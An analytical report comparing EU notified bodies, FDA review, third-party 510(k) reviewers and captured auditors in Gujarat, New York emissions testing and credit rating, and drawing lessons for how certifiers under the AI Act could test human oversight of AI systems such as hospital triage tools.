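The European Commission's *8th notified bodies survey on certifications and applications* (2024) has detailed figures on the queue. By the end of February 2024, manufacturers had filed 20,424 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued 6,978 certificates. For comparison, about 25,000 certificates under the old directives had still been valid in April 2022. The survey also asked the bodies how long they took to issue a certificate after signing an agreement with the manufacturer:

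| Time to a new certificate | Bodies, quality system only | Bodies, quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 7% | 5% |
| 6 to 12 months | 47% | 19% |
| 13 to 18 months | 37% | 40% |
| 19 to 24 months | 7% | 21% |
| Over 24 months | 2% | 16% |

More than three quarters of the bodies needed over a year when they also had to examine the product. Some of these figures are estimates from bodies that had not yet issued a certificate. Incomplete submissions were partly to blame for the delays, since only 23% of the bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

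The BioMed Alliance (2025), which speaks for health professionals, accepted that the old directives needed reform but complained that devices were disappearing from the market, that there was too little central capacity to run the system, and that clinical evidence was not transparent enough. Slow certification can also harm patients if a maker withdraws a useful device because it can't or won't renew the certificate.

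In December 2025 the European Commission published an evaluation of the 2017 rules and proposed to revise them. Team-NB (2026) reports that about 50 experts from notified bodies drew up a joint response in April 2026, while the proposal was still open for comment. One of their four working groups focused on keeping preventive safeguards throughout a device's life, and notified bodies earn fees from those safeguards.

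### Whether the checks got better

Notified bodies came under closer supervision, and there are signs that they became stricter. They withdrew more than 1,000 certificates in 2014, according to a Team-NB survey described in SRA's *EU medtech notified bodies continue with tough act*. The reasons included major breaches of the rules and manufacturers' refusal to be audited. A body that withdraws a certificate risks losing a client, so the withdrawals are better evidence of strictness than a new code of conduct. In April 2014, most of the 42 bodies at a meeting in Brussels said they had started unannounced audits or were trying them out. Only five of the 22 bodies assessed in the previous year had done any.

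There is much less evidence about results. In June 2014 EU Reporter noted that there was no reliable information on the number or effects of unannounced audits. The European Commission later concluded that the compulsory joint assessments had helped to harmonise standards across Europe, but it was judging a programme it helped to run. According to the paper on medical software, the new requirements are significantly tougher, and nobody can yet fully understand their effect.

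The number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict notified bodies are. By February 2024 they had refused 454 applications under the new regulation, about 2% of the total. Of the reasons they gave, 55% were that the device fell outside the body's designation and 17% that the application was incomplete. A manufacturer whose device fails on safety will often fix the problem or withdraw the application, and neither outcome necessarily appears as a refusal. The number would therefore be low whether the bodies checked devices very well or approved nearly everything.

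Notified bodies defend their record by pointing to the small share of devices that go wrong. After an international investigation by journalists into faulty implants, Team-NB argued in its *Team NB Statement* (2018) that "very few" of the hundreds of thousands of devices in use were a cause for concern. This is a good reason not to judge the whole sector by PIP. But most devices would probably be safe even if nobody checked them, so a low failure rate does not show how much the checks contributed. The total also includes many low-risk products, and the PIP case showed how many failures of a high-risk device can go unreported.

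A stronger defence of private bodies is that they can expand more easily than public ones. The MHRA argued in 2012 that the EU market had more than 400,000 different devices, and that private bodies could specialise and add staff in a way that public ones could not. It saw no evidence that a fundamental change would make patients safer. Waiting times since then have weakened the claim that private bodies can easily add capacity when demand rises, although tougher designation rules were partly responsible for the delays. The MHRA itself was also worried about how much the bodies' performance varied.

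Team-NB has also tried to police its members. After the undercover test, it made its code of conduct mandatory (Team-NB's *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants*). In the first round of audits under the code, three of nine members needed a follow-up visit to prove that they had corrected their failings (Team-NB's *Audits following the Code of conduct requirements* (2014)). The association deserves credit for publishing this. But it had about 28 members at the time, so its code did not bind most of the notified bodies in Europe.

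### What carries over to human oversight

The AI Act lets notified bodies either insist on a test with real overseers or accept the provider's documents. Medical device certifiers had a similar choice over unannounced audits. Fourteen had reserved the right to make unannounced visits but never made one, and most bodies started making them only after the Commission spelled out what it expected and national authorities passed that on. Notified bodies for AI will probably behave the same way, so seeded-error tests are unlikely to become routine unless a standard or a notifying authority requires them.

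A file review may be an even weaker check on human oversight than it was on breast implants. PIP had to lie about its gel to pass, but the maker of a triage system can describe its override button and training course accurately and the nurses may still miss half of the bad rankings. If the provider picks the nurses for a test, even a good score could give false reassurance, as PIP's compliant samples did in 2001.

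Human oversight is harder to test than a medical device, which limits the comparison. A laboratory can take an implant off the shelf, stretch its shell and analyse its gel, and another implant from the same batch should give nearly the same result. A team of overseers can't be tested this way, because its members change from shift to shift and may be more alert during a test than on an ordinary night.

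A notified body can inspect a device factory unannounced because the manufacturer has agreed to this in its contract, but it has no such contract with the hospital where the overseers work. When oversight fails, there may also be no broken part to test in a laboratory, whereas surgeons could report ruptured implants.

Device regulation includes some methods for checking how people perform. The annexes to the European Commission's proposed revision list "simulated use" among the tests that can go into a device's technical file. A seeded-error test with nurses would be a demanding version of that. The MHRA also sent staff to observe notified bodies' assessors at work and judge their competence. A notifying authority could do the same when a notified body tests a team of overseers.

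A notifying authority could also use the reporters' method. The BMJ had used it before, in a trial published in 1998, when it sent peer reviewers hundreds of copies of a research paper with errors planted in it. The authority could send a notified body the file of a fictitious triage system, including data showing that nurses missed most of the system's mistakes. If authorities across the EU sent the same file to every designated body, they would learn how many would approve the system, which the test with the fictitious hip could not show.

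## Does review by a government agency catch more?

Review by a government agency probably catches more, but mainly where the agency also demands better evidence. The best test is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own staff review many of the medical devices that notified bodies certify in Europe. Safety alerts and recalls were later about twice as common for devices approved first in Europe as for those approved first in the United States. But the FDA also requires larger clinical trials for high-risk devices than European law did. Unsafe devices get past FDA staff too when the agency requires little evidence.

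Manufacturers have two main routes to the American market. For the riskiest devices, such as implantable pacemakers, they must get premarket approval by showing that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Most other devices that need a review go through the "510(k)" route. The manufacturer has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already authorised, and does not have to test the device on people.

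### Devices approved on both sides of the Atlantic

In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) studied 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a European CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They searched European and American databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

| Approved first in | Devices | Devices with a safety alert or recall |
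|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After Hwang and colleagues adjusted for time, medical field, regulatory pathway and company size, devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

All 309 devices had a CE mark, so the European system had approved both groups. The FDA also later approved 129 of the 232 "EU first" devices. The other 103 had no American approval by the end of the study, in some cases perhaps because the manufacturer never applied. The study therefore does not directly compare FDA-approved devices with devices that only a notified body had approved. It found that devices did better when the FDA had approved them first, but this does not show that FDA reviewers spotted faults that notified bodies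 had missed.

### Whether something else explains the gap

Time on the market is unlikely to explain the gap. A device on sale for longer has more time to go wrong, but the adjusted figure compares rates over time, not totals. Sales could matter more, since a fault is more likely to surface in a device that thousands of patients use, and the adjustments did not include sales. However, leaving out sales probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because European doctors tend to hold back from new devices until trial results appear, as Hwang said in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*.

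Gaps in European records probably also hide part of it. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes researchers who asked manufacturers about 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in the UK, including which body had approved each one. Only four manufacturers supplied the information.

The type of device is a more serious problem, because manufacturers choose where to launch first. According to TCTMD, the median gap between approvals was one month for devices on the US 510(k) route, but 36 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. High-risk devices therefore had much more reason to start in Europe. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval also had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices, despite stricter review.

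If every "EU first" device had been high-risk and every "US first" device had not, that difference in risk alone could have produced a ratio close to the one Hwang and colleagues found. The real groups were more mixed, and adjusting for regulatory pathway should have removed some of the effect.

Later figures suggest that the share of life-supporting devices in each group explains little of the gap between them. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* covers 230 devices that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, of which 184 had launched abroad first. Of the devices launched abroad first, 31% were life-supporting or life-sustaining, compared with 17% of those launched first in the United States. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a separate sample of FDA-approved devices, in which 47% of life-supporting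 devices had a serious recall, compared with 30% of the others. Combining these figures gives an expected serious recall rate of about 35% for devices launched abroad first and 33% for the rest. That difference is far too small to account for a near-tripling, though the groups may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how experimental the design was.

### How much the extra trials contribute

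Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, looked at the evidence rules directly. They studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, between 2004 and 2013. Notified bodies certified only that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it was effective. The consequences were large:

- European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11.
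- Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.
- Manufacturers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents but for only 20% of those sold only in Europe.
- Where there was a published trial, it had 1,313 patients on average for FDA-approved stents and 280 for the others.

Grennan and Town then tracked European hospitals' use of stents already on sale there. When a stent was in an American trial, its use increased and became steadier. Stents not in a trial showed neither change. European doctors were most likely learning from the American trials, and Grennan and Town found almost no sign that they learned from using the stents themselves.

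In Grennan and Town's economic model, which weighs better information against later access, Europe would have gained from requiring trials at least 16 months longer. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best available. The result may not hold for other products, because the stent market is large and its buyers are unusually attentive. The study also did not test whether public officials assess safety better than private certifiers do. Grennan and Town note that they could not study differences in the safety standard because both systems required evidence of safety.

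The evidence behind European approvals was also harder to examine. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) wanted to compare the clinical data behind European and American approvals. The data that notified bodies had relied on were not available, so the researchers had to use Austrian reimbursement assessments instead. Only seven of the 27 newly certified devices they studied also had FDA approval.

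### What the FDA misses

The 510(k) route shows that a government agency can let risky devices through when the rule it applies is undemanding. A manufacturer may claim equivalence to an older device even if that device has had a class I recall, the FDA's category for the most dangerous faults. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) reports that new devices authorised on the basis of such a device had 6.4 times the risk of a class I recall, compared with matched devices. The FDA's staff had no commercial reason to pass these products, and the earlier recalls were in the agency's own records, but the rule allowed the comparison.

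*Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022* covers 157 heart devices with Class I recalls. Manufacturers had beforehand clinically tested 85% of the devices with full premarket approval, but only 6% of the 510(k) devices. Since all 157 were recalled, the figures can't show how many recalls more testing would have prevented. According to *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device registries, an Institute of Medicine report called for an end to the 510(k) route because that route could not assure safety and effectiveness.

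Even the stricter route misses many faults. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. Craven reports that 35% had a serious recall by July 2025 and that about 72% of the recalls had causes that predated approval, such as a design fault. Better trials seem to have helped with the worst faults. Class I recalls affected 33% of devices whose main study had no control group, 12% of those whose study used past patients as the control, and 6% of those whose study had a control group treated at the same time. Few other features that reviewers could see before approval predicted a recall.

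Timing is part of the reason. The main studies typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. A pre-sale test of human oversight would similarly miss the problem if overseers became less alert after a year of mostly correct rankings.

### Private reviewers and agency staff on the same files

Since 1997 the FDA has let accredited private organisations do the first review of some low- and moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer sends its 510(k) file to one of them, which applies the FDA's criteria and recommends for or against clearance. FDA staff then have 30 days by law to make the final decision. Private and public reviewers therefore assess the same device under the same rule, unlike in the comparisons with Europe.

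The early results were poor. During negotiations over the agency's funding, RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported on a survey in which FDA staff who handled these files found major problems in 80% of them, such as a missing comparison with the older device or no explanation of why the two were equivalent. FDA staff may be inclined to think their own reviews are better, but whether a file contains a comparison is a factual question.

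In *Eliminating Routine FDA Re-Review of Third Party 510(k) Reviews* (2018), the FDA acknowledged that its staff had routinely redone the private review "for many types of devices". It set a goal that by late 2021 at least 85% of files would need no substantive second review. It attributed the problem largely to the programme itself, because the law had allowed some devices into the programme that were too complex, and private reviewers lacked the FDA's training, templates, experienced mentors and confidential records of past devices. Without those records, a private reviewer may miss a weakness that an FDA reviewer has seen in similar products.

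The latest figures come from the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, which runs to March 2026:

| Fiscal year (from October) | Files finished | Cleared by FDA | Refused by FDA | Withdrawn, deleted or other | Average days, first private review | Average days, FDA review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 64 | 4 | 9 | 102 | 31 |
| 2024 | 67 | 60 | 1 | 6 | 96 | 29 |
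| 2025 | 61 | 51 | 4 | 6 | 74 | 41 |
| 2026, first half | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 17 |

The private reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 devices. The FDA refused nine of them, or about 4%, and asked for more information 64 times. The figures for the first half of 2026 may get worse, because 15 files were still pending and difficult files take longest.

All 233 of the private reviewers' recommendations were favourable. That could be rubber-stamping, but the private review also includes the time a manufacturer spends correcting problems, and one that can't correct them may give up before the file reaches the FDA. The nine refusals are stronger evidence that private reviewers miss problems, because in each case a private reviewer had judged the device equivalent and the FDA disagreed. However, the FDA may have been wrong in some of those cases, and nobody gives private reviewers a sample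 of the FDA's own clearances to check. Two companies also handled 244 of the 255 files accepted, so the results may reflect those two companies more than private review in general.

The performance report omits how often FDA staff redid a review, so it does not show whether the agency met its 85% goal. Staff decided 87% of the finished cases from 2023 within 30 days, but only 71% of those from 2025.

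The 2018 plan contains a useful method for supervising private verifiers. FDA staff would recheck every file from a new reviewer. Once the reviewer had proved reliable, staff would accept a set number of files without a recheck and then audit one. The gaps between audits would grow while the results stayed good, and a bad result could bring back full rechecking. A notifying authority could treat a notified body's first few assessments of human oversight in the same way.

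### Fifteen users and a realistic task

The FDA also has long experience with a close relative of the seeded-error test. In human factors validation, a manufacturer watches people use the finished device and records their mistakes. The FDA's guidance of 2016 includes several conditions that would suit a test of the triage nurses:

- *Participants.* They should represent the real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. Nurses and doctors who used a device differently would count as two groups. The manufacturer's own employees should not take part, except in rare cases.
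- *Tasks.* The test should cover every critical task in a natural order, including rare situations where a mistake could cause serious harm. The manufacturer must define success in advance.
- *Training.* Participants should get only the training that real users would get, and some time should pass before the test so that they can forget part of it.
- *Results.* Observers record errors and "close calls", in which a user makes a mistake but recovers in time. Interviews follow, but they can't replace observation, because people often don't notice their own errors.

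Under the guidance, a manufacturer must also respond to serious user errors with data showing that its changes work, not just a promise of better instructions or more training. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is close to a failure of oversight. In it, a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms.

Fifteen people are enough to find most design problems. The guidance cites an experiment on computer software in which groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. They are far too few to establish that errors are rare. Suppose that each of 15 nurses sees one faulty ranking and all of them catch it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − p)¹⁵. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

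p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

If all 15 nurses catch the fault, the tester can be 95% confident that nurses miss no more than about 18% of faults. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 nurses without a single miss, and lowering it below 1% would take 299. A small test is better at exposing bad oversight than at confirming good oversight. If nurses missed 40% of faults, all 15 would catch the fault only about one time in 2,000, but if they missed 10%, all 15 would catch it about one time in five.

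FDA guidance describes this testing as primarily qualitative, meant to find and fix the part of the design that causes errors, not to measure how often they occur. Slides from a National Academies board on how people and systems work together criticise this approach because the FDA expects statistics for matters such as sterility. But the slides add that manufacturers had tried to game numerical targets by claiming to have beaten them without explaining the remaining failures.

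Both approaches are useful for checking human oversight. The FDA's approach would show, for example, that nurses overlook a warning because it is grey on a grey background, and would lead the provider to change it. But a hospital could not learn from it what share of bad rankings its staff will catch.

### AI devices

The FDA has more experience with AI products than any notified body has under the AI Act, but most of that experience is with the software. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched FDA recall records to the 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared by November 2024 in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Nearly all such devices take the 510(k) route.

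Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, some of them several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may fail to catch early failures of AI. They propose either testing devices in patients before clearance or letting clearance lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

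Lee and colleagues' figures do not prove that validation prevents recalls. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which they tentatively link to investor pressure. These companies may also sell more devices, and so have more chances to discover a fault.

The recalls and validation studies provide little evidence about oversight. Diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind a doctor is supposed to notice, led to 109 of the 182 recalls. A recall doesn't show whether doctors had been catching these errors or acting on them before then. Lee and colleagues also count a test on old patient data as clinical validation. Such a test can measure how often the software is right without involving a doctor who has to decide whether to believe it. Ten years after the human factors guidance, most public evidence on AI devices still concerns the device alone.

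### Fees, careers and staff

The FDA depends on fees from the device industry, although, as a government agency, it does not depend on any single client's fee. Manufacturers have paid it to review devices since 2002. Congressional Research Service's *The FDA Medical Device User Fee Program* (2016) notes that these fees are so important to the agency's budget that Congress regards the law renewing them as "must pass". Legislators have attached other provisions to that law, including rules on what the FDA may delegate to private reviewers.

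The FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and the agency's performance goals every five years. A manufacturer that dislikes a decision can't take its business to another agency, which is an advantage over the European system. But manufacturers have influence as a group, and it favours speed. One shared goal is the total time to a decision on a 510(k) file, which the FDA reported missing for fiscal year 2024. It is easier to set a goal for decision time than for safety, because nobody can count the unsafe devices a reviewer missed.

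The fees can also pay for expertise. According to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a comparison of the agreements by the consultancy Innolitics, the draft for 2028 to 2032 is the first to name generative AI and AI agents as areas the FDA will staff. If the agreement takes effect, the companies that make these products will help pay the FDA staff who review them.

The prospect of a later job with a manufacturer could also influence reviewers. A reviewer who hopes for one may not want a reputation for being difficult, but could also have more reason to become an expert. Recall rates can't show which effect is stronger.

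The evidence on agencies' capacity is much firmer. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined how the FDA supervises the removal or repair of faulty devices. FDA officials said they often lacked the staff to read manufacturers' progress reports or to check recalls in person. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, but it took longer in 74% of cases between 2020 and 2024, up from 51% between 2005 and 2009.

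The FDA tried to hire three more people to oversee recalls and a fourth on contract, but the federal hiring freeze of early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the contract was cancelled. In early 2025, officials told GAO that they considered the agency's 2023 to 2027 workforce plan obsolete. In March 2025 the government announced a reorganisation that would shrink the FDA's workforce, without a new assessment of how many people the agency needed to oversee recalls.

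GAO's findings show that an agency can keep all its legal powers but lose the ability to use them because of a decision unrelated to medical devices. They do not show that approvals became worse, since GAO examined recalls rather than the review of new devices. The FDA can order a recall, but manufacturers voluntarily started all 3,934 recalls in those five years. An authority under the AI Act with the right to enter a hospital could likewise end up relying on what the hospital and the provider choose to report.

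### Agency or evidence rule

Most of the FDA's measurable advantage over notified bodies could come from the evidence it requires. American stent trials gave doctors better information, regardless of who reviewed the results. Among devices the FDA reviewed, those with properly controlled studies had fewer class I recalls. A European law could have required the same trials and left the assessment to notified bodies.

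The evidence for government agencies in particular is weaker. The nine refusals suggest that a second review by public staff catches some errors, but another private reviewer might have caught them too. A fairer test would be to send a random sample of files, plus a few with planted flaws, to both kinds of reviewer, with neither seeing the other's verdict. The FDA's programme already has almost everything needed to run such a test.

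An agency has two advantages that competing certifiers would still lack if the evidence rules changed. It is the only route to the market, so a manufacturer can't look for a more lenient reviewer. It also sees every manufacturer's file. If one authority held the test results for all triage systems, it could tell a manufacturer, for example, that nurses catch 60% of faults with its product and 85% with a competitor's. A notified body would have results only for its own clients' products.

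Neither advantage helps if the agency doesn't ask for the results. A data protection authority acting as the notified body for a police face recognition system could accept a description of the override button instead, as readily as a private certifier could.

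## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor?

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit tend to underreport problems. The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while independent engineers who measured again found 59% above it. When the factories no longer chose or paid the auditors, and engineers rechecked some of the results, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

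### When a false pass pays

Suppose a notified body tests the hospital's triage system and finds that nurses miss most of the bad rankings. The provider pays the body €50,000 a year and would normally stay for another five years. If the body refuses the certificate, there is a 60% chance that the provider will take its business elsewhere. An honest report therefore puts this much at risk:

60% × €50,000 × 5 = €150,000

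A false pass has a cost too. If it came to light, the body might lose €1 million through damages, departing clients and perhaps the loss of its designation. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost is:

5% × €1,000,000 = €50,000

The body is then €100,000 better off with the false pass. Suppose a second inspector carries out back-checks, independently inspecting a sample of cases the auditor has already reported on. If these raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected cost of a false pass rises to €200,000, which is more than the body gains from it. The expected cost equals the gain when the chance of discovery is 15%.

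These amounts are invented, and the calculation is crude. It counts fees, although the body would lose only the profit on them. If profit were a third of the fee, the body would have €50,000 at stake, and a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to balance the two sides. The calculation also leaves out the money an auditor saves by not doing the work.

Audit capture, the drift of an auditor's findings towards the interests of the party it audits, may happen without the auditor weighing up the benefits or deciding to lie. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who suggested that auditors cannot psychologically stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

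The calculation still shows what reforms could change. If an authority assigns the auditor at random for a fixed term, the provider can't dismiss it for an unfavorable report, so the 60% falls to almost zero. A flat fee from a common pool stops the provider from paying more for a favorable report, and back-checks raise the 5%.

Each measure is weak by itself. With random assignment but only a 5% chance of discovery, a secret payment of just over €50,000 would still make a false pass worthwhile for the auditor. At 20%, the payment would have to exceed €200,000. With back-checks but no random assignment, the provider can still look for an auditor known to be lenient.

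### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat's audit scheme began in 1996 by order of the state's High Court. Each plant with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards that looked strict: auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

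Judging by their fees, many auditors appear to have skipped some of the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new scheme in 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

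- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- *Pooled fees.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- *Back-checks.* Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random 20% of the auditors' readings without notice. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the audit.
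- *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. This made it possible to compare both schemes with independent measurements:

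| | Old rules | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than back-checkers found a reading within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old rules, auditors seem to have made up results that would pass without attracting attention. Even some very clean plants apparently got readings just under the limit, perhaps because making up a safe number cost less than taking a real measurement. The new scheme removed most of the false passes, but auditors still invented some readings, since they reported far too many just under the limit.

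At least part of the improvement came from the same firms reporting more bad results once their incentives changed, rather than from the scheme attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new scheme.

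Pollution also fell at plants in the new scheme. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group. Part of that gap came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the highest readings reduced the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

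The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. More accurate audits mainly changed the behaviour of these plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

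Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of random assignment, pooled fees, back-checks and accuracy pay, because they had too few plants to test each one alone. The package also included a higher fee, which they argue would have achieved little without monitoring, since auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before.

Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay had an effect, but it is a comparison over time, so something else could have caused the rise. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, which suggests that back-checks also have an effect of their own.

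By a tentative estimate, the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. It ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat's regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, adds that the new guidelines require a second check of auditors' work. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to set fees in advance. This shows that a government found the scheme practical enough to adopt, but not that it works as well on a larger scale.

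### Choosing the auditor

Drivers in New York State choose and pay the garage that tests their vehicle's emissions, but the state fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car passed by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so Bennett and colleagues estimate that one more competitor led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

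The garages had good reason to be lenient, because owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Most of the money at stake came from repairs, since servicing a typical car could cost more than $2,000 a year. Similarly, an auditor can depend on a client that pays only a small audit fee if the auditor hopes to sell it something else.

Areas with many garages may differ in other ways, but two further results suggest that competition for customers raised pass rates. Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The effect was also larger where the test was easier to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed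 two incomplete checks on cars from before 2001 and only one on newer cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones.

In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a similar problem when a state tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. A stricter limit achieves less when the tester has enough discretion to get around it.

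New York's fixed prices did not prevent leniency, and may have encouraged it by leaving garages to compete on results instead of price. A pooled fee for AI assessments could have the same weakness if providers still chose their assessors. Official audits did not end leniency in New York either. In 2010, officials audited every garage at least once, openly or undercover, and revoked 66 licences.

Competition may also have made credit ratings less accurate. Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that as Fitch grew, the other two gave higher ratings that predicted default less accurately. The paper offers several explanations, and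 the timing alone does not show that the agencies raised ratings to keep clients.

Competition between rating agencies doesn't always raise ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a study of government debt, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share.

### Paying the auditor

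Researchers can also compare credit ratings from before and after the rated company began to pay. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds, while S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and matched Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating, which made the conflict of interest greater. The average increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

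Higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents evidence that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting default than agencies paid by investors, possibly because paying clients share more information. The increase in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence of inflation than it first appears. An AI provider may likewise be more open with a notified body it hired than with an inspector it did not choose.

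Modern loan contracts give more direct evidence of a conflict. In some, the interest rate rises automatically when an agency downgrades the borrower. For example, a downgrade from A to A- would have cost Disney up to about $225,000 a year on one credit line. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that when the cost of a downgrade to such borrowers was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop of 26% from the average. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

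Herpfer and Maturana also compared the same loan at different times after the company had signed, which addresses the concern that safer companies might have been more willing to sign these contracts. The pattern held even after a collapse in commodity prices that everyone could see, so it doesn't seem to depend on borrowers hiding bad news. Their study is not an experiment, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of their tests.

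Who pays for the audit seems to matter less when the audited company's customer controls the arrangement. Many brands use private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for violations such as child labour and blocked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 suppliers by one large auditing company. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations when the brand paid and 5.9 when the supplier or its agent paid, a difference of 8%.

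The gap is much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A supplier that pays but can't easily replace the auditor has less influence over the result. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same supplier, which rules out lasting differences between factories as the cause, but nobody had assigned the payer at random. They also had no back-checks to show how many violations either group of auditors missed.

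Audits also found 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the supplier before, regardless of who paid. Teams whose members had taken more of the company's training courses found more violations. A fixed term protects an auditor from dismissal, but an auditor who returns every year could become less critical. An authority might therefore assign the firm for several years and rotate its staff.

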